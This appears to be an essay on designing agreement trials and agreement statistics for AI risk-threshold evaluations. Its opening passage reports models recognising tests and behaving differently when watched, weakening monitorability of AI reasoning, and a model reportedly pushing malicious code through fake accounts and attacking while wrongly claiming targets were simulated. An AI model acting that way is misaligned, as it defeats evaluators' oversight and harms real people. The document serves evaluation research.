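Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test affects its models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and an AI judge scored them. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the signals linked a belief that the situation was a test to a specific choice by the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was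 36 percent.

But cheema points out that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of this effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a test score for it. An evaluator with only black-box access couldn't repeat the measurement, since it depends on internal signals.

Such an evaluator could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that method may not stay reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) explains that a common way to oversee AI agents is to have another AI review their actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties this oversight depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release, some faster than they expected. Two evaluators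 with different results may therefore find it harder to tell whether the model recognised one of their tests.

Realistic environments reduce the problem but don't remove it. The Singapore and Korea institutes tried to hide signs, such as file paths, that their tools were running locally, and still found cases in which a model behaved as though it had detected that it was in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the July incident, says that Anthropic and AISI, a government evaluator, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. A clearer threshold wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but the evaluators could learn more by running the same tasks in more and less realistic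 versions and comparing the results.

Evaluators also need to decide beforehand how to count harmful behaviour when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated repeats of the July test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. One evaluator might excuse such an attack as a mistake about the setting, while another might count it in full. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating this behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

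## Have evaluators judge the same cases independently

In an agreement trial, several evaluators apply a draft threshold to the same cases, and an organiser records each verdict before the evaluators confer. The best time to run one is before a company adopts the threshold, while the wording is still easy to change.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind on an AI risk threshold, and official guidance doesn't recommend one. In July, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes, issued a best-practice document on AI evaluations. It doesn't cover interpreting results, so it doesn't cover deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

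The closest published exercise is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents. One person rated the severity of each threat, and eight people from universities and industry then applied the same scoring guide independently. The 25 threats included some close to the boundary of the "High" band, and the main hypothesis was that agreement would reach a minimum level. Of the eight people's 120 ratings, 111 matched the original band. But they only scored 21 separate features of each threat, and the researchers used a fixed procedure to turn those scores into a band, so the exercise didn't test whether people would agree about what "High" means.

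### The same dossier or fresh tests

In a dossier trial, every evaluator receives the same dossier of test results and documents. If their verdicts differ, the cause must be how they read the threshold, how they weighed the evidence or how sure they wanted to be before deciding. A dossier trial can't show whether a second team would have produced the same evidence. If a test was faulty, all the evaluators judge the same faulty result and may still agree.

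In a fresh-test trial, every evaluator gets the same access to the model and runs their own tests. This is closer to the real requirement, because it shows whether another team starting from nothing would reach the same verdict. When verdicts differ, though, the organiser can't easily tell whether the cause was the wording, the harness or chance. Baek and colleagues had this difficulty with the 23-point gap between Singapore's and Korea's results.

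A dossier trial mainly requires experts' reading time. Fresh tests also need engineers, computation and the developer's cooperation. Baek and colleagues' exercise took 360 runs at each institute. For the simulated network attack described earlier, ten runs of 100 million tokens each use a billion tokens per model, so six evaluators each testing 24 models would use 144 billion. Token use is also hard to predict. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that taking one programming tool away from a model raised its token use on a hacking benchmark by 604 million, or 13 times.

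An organiser who can run a few new tests can learn more from them by having the evaluators swap evidence. Suppose Evaluators A and B each test a model, and A answers "crossed" while B answers "not crossed". Each writes up its evidence, then judges the model from the other's write-up. If A reads B's evidence and also answers "not crossed", the disagreement came from the tests. If A still answers "crossed", the two disagree about the threshold or the weight of the evidence. Both effects can be large. In the AgentStripes ratings of AI agents, Naik and colleagues found that 25.1 percent of individual ratings differed when both the evidence and the panel of AI judges changed, and 13.2 percent when only the panel changed.

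A sensible order is a dossier trial with many cases, to fix the wording, followed by fresh tests of two or three models.

### Cases and evaluators

Most of the cases should be difficult ones near the threshold, because that is where wording changes verdicts. A few clear cases help the organiser spot an evaluator who has misread the instructions. The mix strongly affects the overall agreement rate. If evaluators always agree on clear cases and agree half the time on difficult ones, overall agreement is 67 percent with 8 clear and 16 difficult cases, but 83 percent with 16 clear and 8 difficult, even though the threshold is the same. The organiser should fix the mix beforehand and report the two groups separately. Someone other than the evaluators must also decide beforehand which cases are difficult, because it would be circular to choose them by where evaluators later disagreed.

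Real cases contain the gaps and contradictions that evaluators meet in practice, but few models are near any given threshold, and specialists may recognise those that are. Constructed cases let the organiser change one detail, such as the baseline, and hold everything else constant, but an author who knows the threshold tends to supply exactly the evidence it requires. The dividing cases from the mark-up stage are a good source of constructed cases.

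More evaluators make a panel's average steadier without making any one evaluator more reliable. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) gives figures for clinicians who rated the quality of diabetes advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability was 0.272 for a single clinician and 0.529 for the average of three. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *n* raters, each with reliability *r*, is

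*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of six clinicians' judgments would be fairly dependable, with a reliability of 0.69, but a single clinician's judgment would still have a reliability of 0.272. The requirement on thresholds concerns individual evaluators, so a trial should measure how often individuals match. Extra evaluators are still useful, because with only two the organiser can't tell which of them is unusual. Once there are five or six, adding cases is probably more informative than adding evaluators.

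The organiser needs written criteria for competence before any verdicts arrive, because otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a dissenter as unqualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require deep expertise across AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and would let organisations form consortia if none has all of it. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between industry and auditing observe cooling-off periods. Some evaluators already follow published principles. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk before release, builds on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

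Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the same AI answers about mental health, and single-rater reliability was below 0.40 on every factor. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreement was systematic because they held different clinical views about what an AI should do. Three experts from one school of thought might have agreed far more, so an organiser who wants to know how a threshold will be received in public should recruit from several schools.

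### Collecting the verdicts

Evaluators shouldn't know the developer's verdict, because someone who has read "not crossed" may look for reasons to confirm it. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, human annotators could consult the AI judges' evaluations while making their own. This may have reduced the measured disagreement between people and AI judges. For real models, the organiser should remove names and dates, and ask evaluators afterwards whether they recognised the model and remembered its published verdict.

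Evaluators should wait to discuss the cases until everyone has submitted a verdict. They can then revise their verdicts, as long as the organiser keeps both sets and calculates agreement from the first.

Evaluators need an "undecided" option because some evidence supports neither answer, but the organiser must decide beforehand how to count it. Seah and colleagues left out cases that the human annotators marked "NA", partly because the AI judges had no such option. They note that these cases were often difficult even for people, so leaving them out probably made agreement look better. Suppose two evaluators agree on 14 of 24 dossiers, and on each of the other ten, one gives a verdict while the other answers "undecided". Agreement is 58 percent if those ten count as disagreements and 100 percent if they are left out. Evaluators could also agree perfectly by answering "undecided" every time,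 so the results should include the number of undecided verdicts.

Each evaluator should also state the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Two evaluators who put it at 45 and 55 percent may give opposite verdicts despite nearly agreeing, much as METR and Anthropic did over the July models, while two who put it at 55 and 95 percent may give the same verdict despite disagreeing much more.

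Finally, each evaluator should write down which phrase in the threshold and which piece of evidence decided their verdict. If two evaluators cite the same test result but define "significant" differently, the organiser should revise the wording. If they agree on the definition but disagree about how much to trust the test, rewording won't resolve the disagreement.

### What a dossier must contain

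*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test. STREAM is for public reports, but it also works as a checklist for dossiers if the organiser withholds the parts that reveal the developer's judgement.

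| Group of criteria | What to include | What to withhold until the first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat that the test concerns, with a sample question and answer | Scores that the developer thinks would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, unless the threshold itself specifies them |
| Construction and scoring | Number and type of questions, source of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how far graders agreed | |
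| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and token limits | |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were, how they were recruited, and their time, tools and scores, or another comparison | |
| Interpretation | | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for review, internal disagreements |

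Evaluators can meet every STREAM criterion and still use a poor test, because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. It also leaves out human uplift trials and attempts to break safeguards. A dossier for a biological threshold would need extra details about any uplift trial, including how long it lasted and how closely its harmless laboratory task resembled the dangerous one.

Public reports have not contained enough to fill such a dossier. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 23 criteria in STREAM. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or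 the specific results that would have overturned its conclusion.

Individual tests scored lower than these combined figures. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude and 11 of 20 for a test in the o3 report. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over time. Still, an organiser who wanted to use those models would have needed the companies' unpublished records.

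A missing detail can change what an evaluator concludes. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59 percent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct answer per question. On the test designers' harder version, which requires a model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. An evaluator who saw only the scores from the easier version could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

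STREAM has been through something like a small dossier trial, in which five people used a near-final version to score two model reports. McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the criteria. Reed and colleagues found that applying the finished version still took some subjective judgement. For most tests, two of the three researchers worked separately, and all three then met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote. That is a good way to reach a final rating, but an agreement trial has to compare the separate ratings.

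### A worked design

The following trial is a constructed example. A company's draft threshold covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make a known biological weapon. Under the proposed replacement, people with a science degree but no laboratory training attempt a named set of harmless laboratory tasks. The threshold depends on how much more often they succeed with the model than with the internet alone. The model crosses it if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for that difference is above 10 percentage points, and does not cross it if the whole interval is below 10 points. Any other result is "undecided".

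The organiser recruits six evaluators from six organisations and prepares 24 dossiers:

- 4 are clearly below the threshold and 4 clearly above it.
- 16 are near the line. Four of these turn on the size of the improvement, four on the participants' background, four on the baseline and four on how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's abilities.

The replacement wording settles the first three of these issues but doesn't mention elicitation. If every difficult dossier depended on something the new wording defines, the trial's design would favour that wording.

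The organiser divides each type of dossier equally between two sessions and draws lots to put the evaluators into two groups.

| | Session 1: dossiers 1–12 | Session 2: dossiers 13–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators A, B and C | Old wording | New wording |
| Evaluators D, E and F | New wording | Old wording |

Every dossier gets three verdicts under each wording, and every evaluator uses both. At three hours per dossier, the 144 verdicts take 432 hours.

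Swapping the wordings between sessions makes the result depend less on who landed in which group. If three people used the old wording throughout and the other three used the new, there would be only 20 ways to choose the groups. The choice most favourable to the new wording would then come up one time in 20, even if the wording made no difference. But swapping means that D, E and F read the new definitions before the old wording, and may apply them from memory. This would probably make the old wording look clearer than it is, so the organiser also reports the first session separately.

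Before the trial, the organiser publishes the main measure for comparing the wordings, which is the share of evaluator pairs that give the same verdict on the 16 difficult dossiers. Three evaluators form three pairs per dossier, so there are 48 pairs under each wording. "Undecided" counts as a verdict, so if the three evaluators answer "crossed", "crossed" and "undecided", one pair in three agrees. The organiser also specifies the correction for chance agreement and how much improvement would justify adopting the new wording.

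This trial could detect only a large improvement. Suppose the difference in agreement between the wordings varies from dossier to dossier with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The margin of error for the average difference is then about

1.96 × 50 / √16 ≈ 25 points

An increase from 50 to 90 percent would be detectable, but one from 70 to 80 percent would not. Halving the margin of error would take 64 difficult dossiers. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the same six people judge every dossier.

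### Common failures

If a trial contains only easy cases, agreement will be close to perfect under both wordings, and nearly every verdict will be the same. A company could get this result by using only models far too weak to cross the threshold.

Evaluators who trained together may share an interpretation that isn't in the threshold's text. Their agreement then drops when someone from another organisation judges the same dossiers, and their written reasons may cite a rule that the threshold doesn't contain. Practice examples are fine in themselves, and *Beyond the Mandate* used two that didn't count towards the results. But if evaluators need the examples to agree, the company should publish them with the threshold so that later evaluators have them too.

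AI judges are a cheap way to collect more verdicts, but several verdicts from one model are not independent. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge scored 2,160 recorded attempts at tasks and gave the same verdict on a second call 98.2 percent of the time. Counting the two calls as two evaluators would have shown almost perfect agreement, even though the judge matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 percent of attempts. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare work, used three votes from Claude Opus 4.7 and treated their agreement only as a check on the judge's consistency.

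Judges may also treat related models differently. *FUSE* (2026), which covers tests of dangerous capabilities, found that harm scores for GPT models were shifted by 7.9 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared judges from four providers on 200 medical answers. After adjusting for each judge's overall strictness, it found that the odds of a favourable verdict were about 1.4 times as high when the judge and the model came from the same provider. Four providers are too few to show how widely this holds.

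The organiser can look for both problems by adding judges from other families and checking whether agreement falls. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) used three AI models from different developers alongside his own ratings of 55 papers. The four raters agreed closely on whether a paper reported any chance-corrected agreement, which 26 did not. But on the broader question of whether papers had measured agreement suitably, their estimates of the share that had not ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 percent. Models from different developers can still share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, so the organiser should report AI verdicts separately from human ones.

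## Calculate how far the evaluators agree

Once every evaluator has submitted a verdict, the organiser can calculate how often the verdicts match. Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same verdicts. The organiser should therefore publish the full table of verdicts as well as the main measure, so that readers can calculate the others.

### Five measures for one table

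Suppose two evaluators judge the same 40 cases, with these results:

| | B: crossed | B: not crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: crossed | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| A: not crossed | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Total | 7 | 33 | 40 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which they match:

(4 + 30) / 40 = 0.85

That sounds high, but they would often match even if neither had read the evidence. Each answers "crossed" in 7 cases out of 40, or 17.5 percent. If they gave verdicts at random in those proportions, the share of matches would be

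0.175 × 0.175 + 0.825 × 0.825 = 0.711

Chance-corrected measures compare the actual agreement with a figure like this one. Most have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Cohen's kappa takes 0.711 as the chance agreement:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.48

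Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is twice the average share of "crossed" verdicts times the average share of "not crossed" verdicts:

chance agreement = 2 × 0.175 × 0.825 = 0.289

AC1 = (0.85 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.79

The last two measures are agreement on "crossed" and agreement on "not crossed". Agreement on "crossed" is the number of "crossed" verdicts that the other evaluator matched, divided by the total number of "crossed" verdicts. Agreement on "not crossed" is calculated the same way.

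agreement on "crossed" = (2 × 4) / (7 + 7) = 0.57

agreement on "not crossed" = (2 × 30) / (33 + 33) = 0.91

If one evaluator says a model has crossed the threshold, there is only a 57 percent chance that the other says so too.

### Why kappa and AC1 diverge when crossings are rare

In this table, the two estimates of chance agreement, 0.711 and 0.289, add up to 1. They are equal only when half of the verdicts are "crossed". If the evaluators had agreed on 17 crossings and 17 non-crossings and disagreed on the other six cases, both estimates would be 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.70. As crossings become rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC1's falls towards 0.

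Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is the agreement expected if evaluators guessed on every case but gave each verdict as often as they usually do. AC1's estimate is based on the assumption that evaluators guess only on hard cases, and it treats a large majority for one verdict as a sign that few cases were hard. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this problem, points out that AC1's estimate can never exceed 0.5, even if some evaluators classify at random.

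When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be zero or undefined despite high agreement. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports that two raters scoring AI models for geographic data agreed on 13 of 14 models for one feature, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every model the same score and the other differs once, because chance agreement is then also 13/14. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.00 for a feature on which the raters agreed on all 14 models. If every score was identical, kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares labels that two AI models gave to research papers, correctly calls kappa undefined in such a case and reports raw agreement and AC1.

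Some statisticians therefore prefer AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. It also describes Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than repairing it.

A small change to the 40 cases supports the objection. If both evaluators answer "not crossed" in 34 cases and each alone answers "crossed" in three, raw agreement is still 0.85. Kappa falls to −0.08, but AC1 rises to 0.83. An organiser who reported only AC1 would report better agreement, even though the evaluators never agreed that a model had crossed.

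Kappa is also closely related to agreement on "crossed". When both evaluators answer "crossed" equally often, random verdicts would give an agreement on "crossed" equal to that share, here 0.175. Correcting for this gives

(0.571 − 0.175) / (1 − 0.175) = 0.48

which is exactly kappa. The low kappa in the original table is therefore not just a mathematical quirk. It reflects the fact that the evaluators often fail to agree on crossings.

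For a safety decision, agreement on "crossed" matters most. A crossing is what triggers safeguards or a halt, and this figure shows how often a second evaluator would confirm one. An organiser also can't improve it by adding easy cases. If the trial had included 60 more models that both evaluators found harmless, the figures would have changed like this:

| Measure | 40 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
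| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on "crossed" | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Agreement on "not crossed" | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agreement on "crossed" is not corrected for chance, so the organiser should report kappa with it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement beside its chance-corrected figures, because in safety tests one label is often much more common than the others.

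The AgentStripes ratings of AI agents show why several measures of agreement are useful. Naik and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of only 0.50 on whether other people could run an agent. This was mostly because the ratings were lopsided, with 74 of 80 the same. None was low enough to affect an agent's level. Agreement on whether an agent reports its failures was 0.22, and here the judges really did disagree. When one judge found a shortfall, another agreed only 25 percent of the time, and these shortfalls could affect an agent's level.

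### More evaluators, missing verdicts and ordered levels

Cohen's kappa is only for two evaluators who both judge every case. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when three or more evaluators choose between unordered categories and every case gets the same number of verdicts. Fleiss' kappa would suit the 24-dossier trial described earlier, because each dossier gets three verdicts under each wording, though not always from the same three people.

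Krippendorff's alpha covers these designs and also allows for missing verdicts and ordered levels. It compares disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the original table, the evaluators disagree on 6 of 40 cases, or 0.15. To find the expected disagreement, pool all 80 verdicts, of which 14 are "crossed" and 66 "not crossed", and draw two at random. The chance that they differ is

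2 × 14 × 66 / (80 × 79) = 0.292

so alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.292 = 0.49, almost the same as kappa.

Ordered levels need one more step, because some disagreements are worse than others. Suppose three evaluators place ten models below OpenAI's High threshold, at High or at Critical:

| Number of models | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
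| 1 | Below High | Below High | High |
| 2 | High | High | High |
| 1 | High | High | Critical |
| 1 | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| 1 | Critical | Critical | No verdict |

If every disagreement counts equally, alpha is 0.79. Ordinal alpha gives more weight to disagreements between levels further apart, and here it is 0.89 because both disagreements are between neighbouring levels. If Evaluator C had placed the model in the second row at Critical, two levels above the others, the equally weighted alpha would still be 0.79, but the ordinal alpha would fall to 0.78.

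The model in the last row still counts because two evaluators judged it, and alpha drops only cases with fewer than two verdicts. Skipping missing verdicts is convenient, but it can hide a serious problem. When Naik and colleagues changed both the evidence and the panel of AI judges, alpha was 0.81 for the features that both panels rated. Yet the two panels put only 11 of 22 agents at the same level, with a kappa of 0.09, hardly better than chance. One panel had often left a feature unrated that the other had rated. Alpha skipped those features, but they affected the levels. When "unrated" was counted as a category, alpha fell to 0.63.

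"Undecided" counts as a verdict rather than missing data, so it stays in the calculation. It describes the evidence rather than the model, so it is not clearly a level between the other two verdicts. Unless the organiser has justified an order in advance, it is safer to treat it as a separate, unordered category.

### How uncertain the figures are

Forty cases give only rough estimates. The table shows approximate 95 percent confidence intervals for the worked example.

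| Measure | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.12 to 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.96 |
| Agreement on "crossed" | 0.57 | 0.22 to 0.85 |
| Agreement on "not crossed" | 0.91 | 0.80 to 0.97 |

The interval for agreement on "crossed" is especially wide because only ten cases received any "crossed" verdict. This figure matters most, so its uncertainty is another reason to include plenty of cases near the threshold.

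A very good result would also leave doubt. If the evaluators had split on only two of the 40 cases, one in each direction, kappa would be 0.83, but its interval would run from 0.59 to 1. A trial of this size can reveal that a threshold is badly worded, but it can't show that good wording produces high agreement.

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases. For the original table, 160 cases would narrow kappa's interval to between 0.30 and 0.66, and narrowing it to 0.1 either side would take about 510 cases. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial hips and knees, needed 59 cases just to test whether kappa differed from 0.50.

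For more complicated designs, organisers can find the interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws cases at random from the trial, putting each back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original. It then recalculates the coefficient and repeats the process, often 2,000 times, as in *Whose Safety?*. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results. The computer has to draw whole cases rather than single verdicts, because verdicts on the same case are related.

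Naik and colleagues used this method to compare levels. When two panels of judges saw the same evidence, they agreed on 27 of 30 agents, and kappa was 0.79, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.00. When the evidence changed as well, kappa was 0.09, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.42. The two intervals don't overlap, so even these small samples give good reason to think that changing the evidence made the levels less stable.

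### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary but thought the scale a useful guide. The kappa of 0.48 in the worked example is "moderate" on their scale, but its interval covers every label from "slight" to "almost perfect".

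The scale is even less suitable for AC1. An AC1 of 0.79 would be labelled "substantial", so an organiser could get a better label by switching to a different coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the labels are inappropriate for AC1.

How much agreement is acceptable also depends on the field. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in children's teeth, notes that agreement good enough for psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work. In August 2026 Caban argued similarly that the scale "has no special authority in AI evaluation" because Landis and Koch developed it for people's ratings in behavioural science. *Whose Safety?* still used the scale's labels in November.

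Krippendorff set stricter standards for alpha. He treated 0.8 as the minimum for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones. Caban builds on these figures and proposes three levels:

- 0.67 for exploratory tests of capability.
- 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness and risk.
- 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a model or has complied with a rule.

A threshold determination belongs in the last group. Caban adds that researchers who miss the required level should conclude that they haven't defined what they are measuring clearly enough, rather than lower the requirement. He cites three psychiatrists who rated AI responses about mental health and reached an alpha of −0.203, which means they disagreed more than they would have by rating at random.

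Evaluators can reach an alpha of 0.80 when the question is factual. In Caban's own survey, alpha was 0.834 when evaluators recorded which agreement coefficient, if any, each paper reported. But it was only 0.37 to 0.54 on three questions that required more interpretation, such as whether the coefficient suited the study.

His levels are better justified than the Landis–Koch labels because he ties them to what a score is used for. But 0.70 and 0.80 are still conventions, and nobody has shown that 0.80 makes a deployment decision safe while 0.75 does not.

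An organiser can make such a number more meaningful by converting it into the share of crossings that a second evaluator would confirm. If both evaluators answer "crossed" equally often, then

agreement on "crossed" = share crossed + kappa × (1 − share crossed)

When 17.5 percent of verdicts are "crossed", a kappa of 0.667 means that a second evaluator would confirm about 73 percent of the crossings the first one reported. A kappa of 0.8 raises this to 84 percent, which still leaves about one crossing in six unconfirmed. A regulator who wanted at least nine in ten confirmed would need a kappa of 0.88.

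If each evaluator still found seven crossings in the 40 cases, they could disagree on no more than two cases for kappa to be above 0.8. Four disagreements, two in each direction, would give a kappa of 0.65. The organiser should therefore set the required level before the trial and say whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval must reach it.

### Disagreement by chance under a clear rule

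Suppose a threshold has no ambiguous words. Two evaluators each run a model ten times on a fixed task, and the model crosses the threshold if it succeeds at least once. Both evaluators have the same access to the model and follow the rule perfectly. The cyber rule that Anterola and colleagues proposed has this form, except that it doesn't specify the number of runs.

If the model's true success rate is 0.1, the chance that an evaluator sees no successes is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, and the chance of at least one is 0.651. The evaluators agree if both see a success or neither does:

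0.651² + 0.349² = 0.55

The two evaluators therefore disagree 45 percent of the time, although neither has made a mistake. If the true success rate is 0.2, they agree 81 percent of the time. If it is 0.1 and each evaluator does 50 runs, they agree 99 percent of the time.

This can make a clear rule look vague. Imagine a fresh-test trial of 40 models, 30 that can never do the task and 10 with a true success rate of 0.1. The expected results are:

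- Raw agreement of 0.89.
- Agreement on "crossed" of 0.65.
- A kappa of about 0.58.

These figures are only a little better than those in the worked table. In more than a quarter of such trials, the evaluators would disagree on six or more models, as they did in that table. An organiser who saw six disagreements might rewrite wording that was already clear. It is better to calculate how much disagreement chance would produce before looking for another cause.

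More runs help, but the 99 percent figure is partly misleading because a rule that requires only one success also becomes stricter with more runs. Agreement can still be close to 50 percent for models with lower success rates. The organiser can make the rule more precise without making it stricter by raising the required number of successes in proportion to the runs, from one in ten to five in 50. The table shows how often two evaluators would agree under each version.

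| True success rate | 10 runs, at least 1 success | 50 runs, at least 1 success | 50 runs, at least 5 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 70% | 54% | 99% |
| 5 percent | 52% | 86% | 81% |
| 10 percent | 55% | 99% | 51% |
| 20 percent | 81% | 100% | 96% |

With five successes required, the evaluators agree much more often about models well below or well above 10 percent. For a model exactly at 10 percent, they still agree only about half the time, however many runs they do.

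A margin around the line deals with these close cases. With 50 runs and a line at 10 percent, the rule could require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to be on one side of the line:

- No successes: not crossed.
- 1 to 9 successes: undecided.
- 10 or more successes: crossed.

For a model with a true rate of 10 percent, the evaluators would then agree 94 percent of the time, nearly always on "undecided". One would answer "crossed" and the other "not crossed" only about once in 4,000 pairs of tests.

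Evaluators can still disagree at the edges of the margin. For a model with a true rate of 20 percent, one evaluator would answer "crossed" and the other "undecided" about half the time. This disagreement is much less serious, especially if "undecided" leads to the same safeguards as "crossed". Four times as many runs would roughly halve the margin.

### Anthropic's biology trial: 1.97 against a line of 2

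Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people with biology are a real example of a result too close to call. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise were asked to write the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme. One group had the model and the internet, and a control group had only the internet.

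Anthropic set two cutoffs in advance for this one test. It would see "an important signal of increasing model capabilities" if the group with the model scored more than twice as high as the control group, or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Meeting either cutoff would not by itself have meant that the model had crossed the company's capability threshold, which at the time concerned help to state weapons programmes.

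| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Multiple of the control group's score | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Average critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

Anthropic gave no confidence interval for the 1.97. In its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that ten people had used Opus 4.5 and that the control group had 11. An outsider can estimate the uncertainty by assuming how much individual scores varied. Dividing 0.668 by 1.97 gives a control score of about 0.34. If scores in both groups had a standard deviation of 0.15, the relative error of the ratio would be roughly

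√((0.15 / 0.668)² / 10 + (0.15 / 0.34)² / 11) = 0.15

The 95 percent interval for the ratio would then run from about 1.5 to 2.6. If scores varied half as much, it would still run from 1.7 to 2.3.

The trial could show that a ratio of 1.97 is below 2 only if individual scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.008, which is far too small to be realistic for people writing long scientific plans. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the trial would need roughly 4,000 people in each group. If the true ratio were 1.97, two evaluators who each repeated the trial at its original size would get results on opposite sides of 2 about half the time.

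The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 could be due to chance, or to participants having four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and only two in the Opus 4 trial. Because of this difference in time, Anthropic compared each group with its own controls. That helps, but extra time might still benefit a group and its controls unequally.

In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 instead of 0.668. If the control score stayed the same, the multiple would fall from 1.97 to 1.80. A change in scoring could therefore move the multiple by more than the distance between the original result and the line.

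The count of critical failures, 5.8, was further from its threshold of 4.5. But with ten participants and a standard deviation of two failures, its interval would run from 4.4 to 7.2, which just includes 4.5.

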